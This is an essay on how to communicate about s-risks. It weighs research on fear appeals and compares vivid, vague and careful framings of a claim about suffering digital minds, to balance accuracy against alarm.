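S-risks are extreme by definition, but some are much worse than others, and the worst is not the most likely. Daniel thought deliberate cruelty makes up only a tiny part of what people should worry about. One of his more plausible examples is that the first digital minds might be able to suffer but not to communicate in language, so their makers could harm them without noticing.

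Readers will understand why rule by a sadistic tyrant would be terrible, but they may conclude that preventing s-risks means stopping evil people, which would do nothing for Daniel's voiceless minds. An account of the voiceless minds is closer to what researchers expect, but it is less gripping and depends on the disputed claim that machines could feel anything. Writers with room for two examples can use both and say which they consider more likely. The 2019 guidelines discouraged vivid scenes that an argument doesn't need, and the risk of misleading readers is a good reason to follow that advice even when they aren't easily upset.

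### Does fear persuade people?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and when they recommended a one-time action. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

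Other reviews suggest more strongly that fear appeals need to offer an effective way to respond. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or denying the danger, when people saw no effective way to respond. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues concluded in 2013, from a small number of suitable experiments, that a threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something about it. Fear without a way to act probably makes some people avoid the subject, even if fear appeals have a positive effect on average.

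Most of this research concerns health, where a frightening leaflet can end by offering a vaccination appointment. Introductions to s-risks have no similar step to offer, because the actions in the table above are mostly long-term commitments or changes in outlook, and few people can take up research on AI systems. A career adviser's readers are better able to act than people who come across a video, so the same frightening passage is more likely to leave the viewers with nothing to do.

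In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 climate messaging interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most, by 12.1%. No intervention made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. If s-risk messages work the same way, writers who judge a text by how widely people share it will learn to write alarming ones, whether or not their readers then do anything useful.

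Messages about AI can also raise concern without much emotional detail. In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of s-risks distracts from present problems.

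None of these experiments used a message about s-risks, so extrapolating from them is risky. Most people already have some idea of what climate change and AI are, whereas someone writing about s-risks has to introduce the danger and the remedy together. The studies also mainly measured what people thought, intended or did, so a message could succeed by those measures and still leave a few readers unable to sleep. An opening warning probably wouldn't solve this, since trigger warnings achieve little.

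tcelferact suggests a simple test for authors, which is to ask what action they want readers to take and to make sure they have a good answer. A commenter thought that despair and resignation are the least useful emotions, and that anger does more to make people act together. The same commenter admitted that anger can polarise people and motivate violence. This is an especially serious drawback for s-risks, given the fear that a reader might turn to violence in order to prevent suffering.

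### One claim written three ways

Suppose an author believes that companies might one day run enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer while doing useful work. She thinks this could exceed all past suffering on Earth, has no good estimate of the probability and isn't sure that machines can suffer at all. She could write:

"AI could soon trap trillions of minds in endless agony."

The sentence conveys how bad she thinks the outcome would be, and nobody will mistake it for an ordinary problem. But she has no evidence for "soon" or "endless", and "trap" suggests a captor who wants the minds to suffer, when she expects indifference. "Could" is technically correct, but most people will take the sentence to mean that the outcome is fairly likely, and it doesn't mention that digital minds may be impossible.

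In an application for research funding, she might prefer:

"Advanced AI poses worst-case risks that deserve more research."

The sentence is defensible and will alienate almost nobody, but it leaves out everything that distinguishes her view from other people's. It is so vague that someone who had never thought about digital minds could have written it, and the funder will probably think of extinction or a cyberattack.

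A longer version is more accurate than either:

"Companies may one day run so many AI systems capable of suffering that their total suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Nobody knows how likely this is, or whether machines can suffer at all. Researchers could start by looking for ways to recognise suffering in a machine."

This version includes the scale, the cause, the uncertainty and something to do. It is less memorable than the first version and wouldn't fit in a headline. It also describes only one path to an s-risk, so a reader who is sure that machines can't feel will dismiss the whole subject. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that industrial animal farming and authoritarian rule would still be dangers even if digital minds were impossible. The author could add a sentence about one of those, but that would make the passage even longer.

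### Whether softening misleads readers

Critics can object that careful framing is a polite form of deception. Suppose an author privately believes that the future will probably contain more misery than happiness, and that an s-risk would be far worse than extinction. If she writes calmly about research priorities, readers will assume she is only moderately worried. A donor might give her money believing she wants humanity to survive at almost any cost. In the discussion of tcelferact's post, some commenters wanted accuracy to take priority over the forum's mood wherever the two conflict.

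The objection is right about the second version above if the donor reads nothing else, but it is weaker against changes of tone. A doctor can calmly tell a patient that a tumour is likely to kill him, and the patient will understand how serious it is without hearing what his last weeks may be like. Likewise, the s-risk author can state her view plainly, without describing a horrifying scene, by writing, "I think this would be worse than human extinction, and I am more pessimistic than most people who study the future."

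Vivid writing can mislead too. The first version may express the author's feelings better than the third, but it gives a false impression of how near and how likely the danger is. Readers who later learn that she had no good estimate may trust her less about everything else.

A writer can soften her tone and leave out images, but she should keep the probability, the severity and any moral assumption that would change what a reader does. She can check her framing by asking whether a reader who later learned her full opinion would feel tricked. Baumann's 2017 introduction would probably pass, since he says in it that his priorities come from his ethics. A headline or one-line description of an organisation may have no room for these details, in which case donors and recruits need at least a link to a fuller statement.
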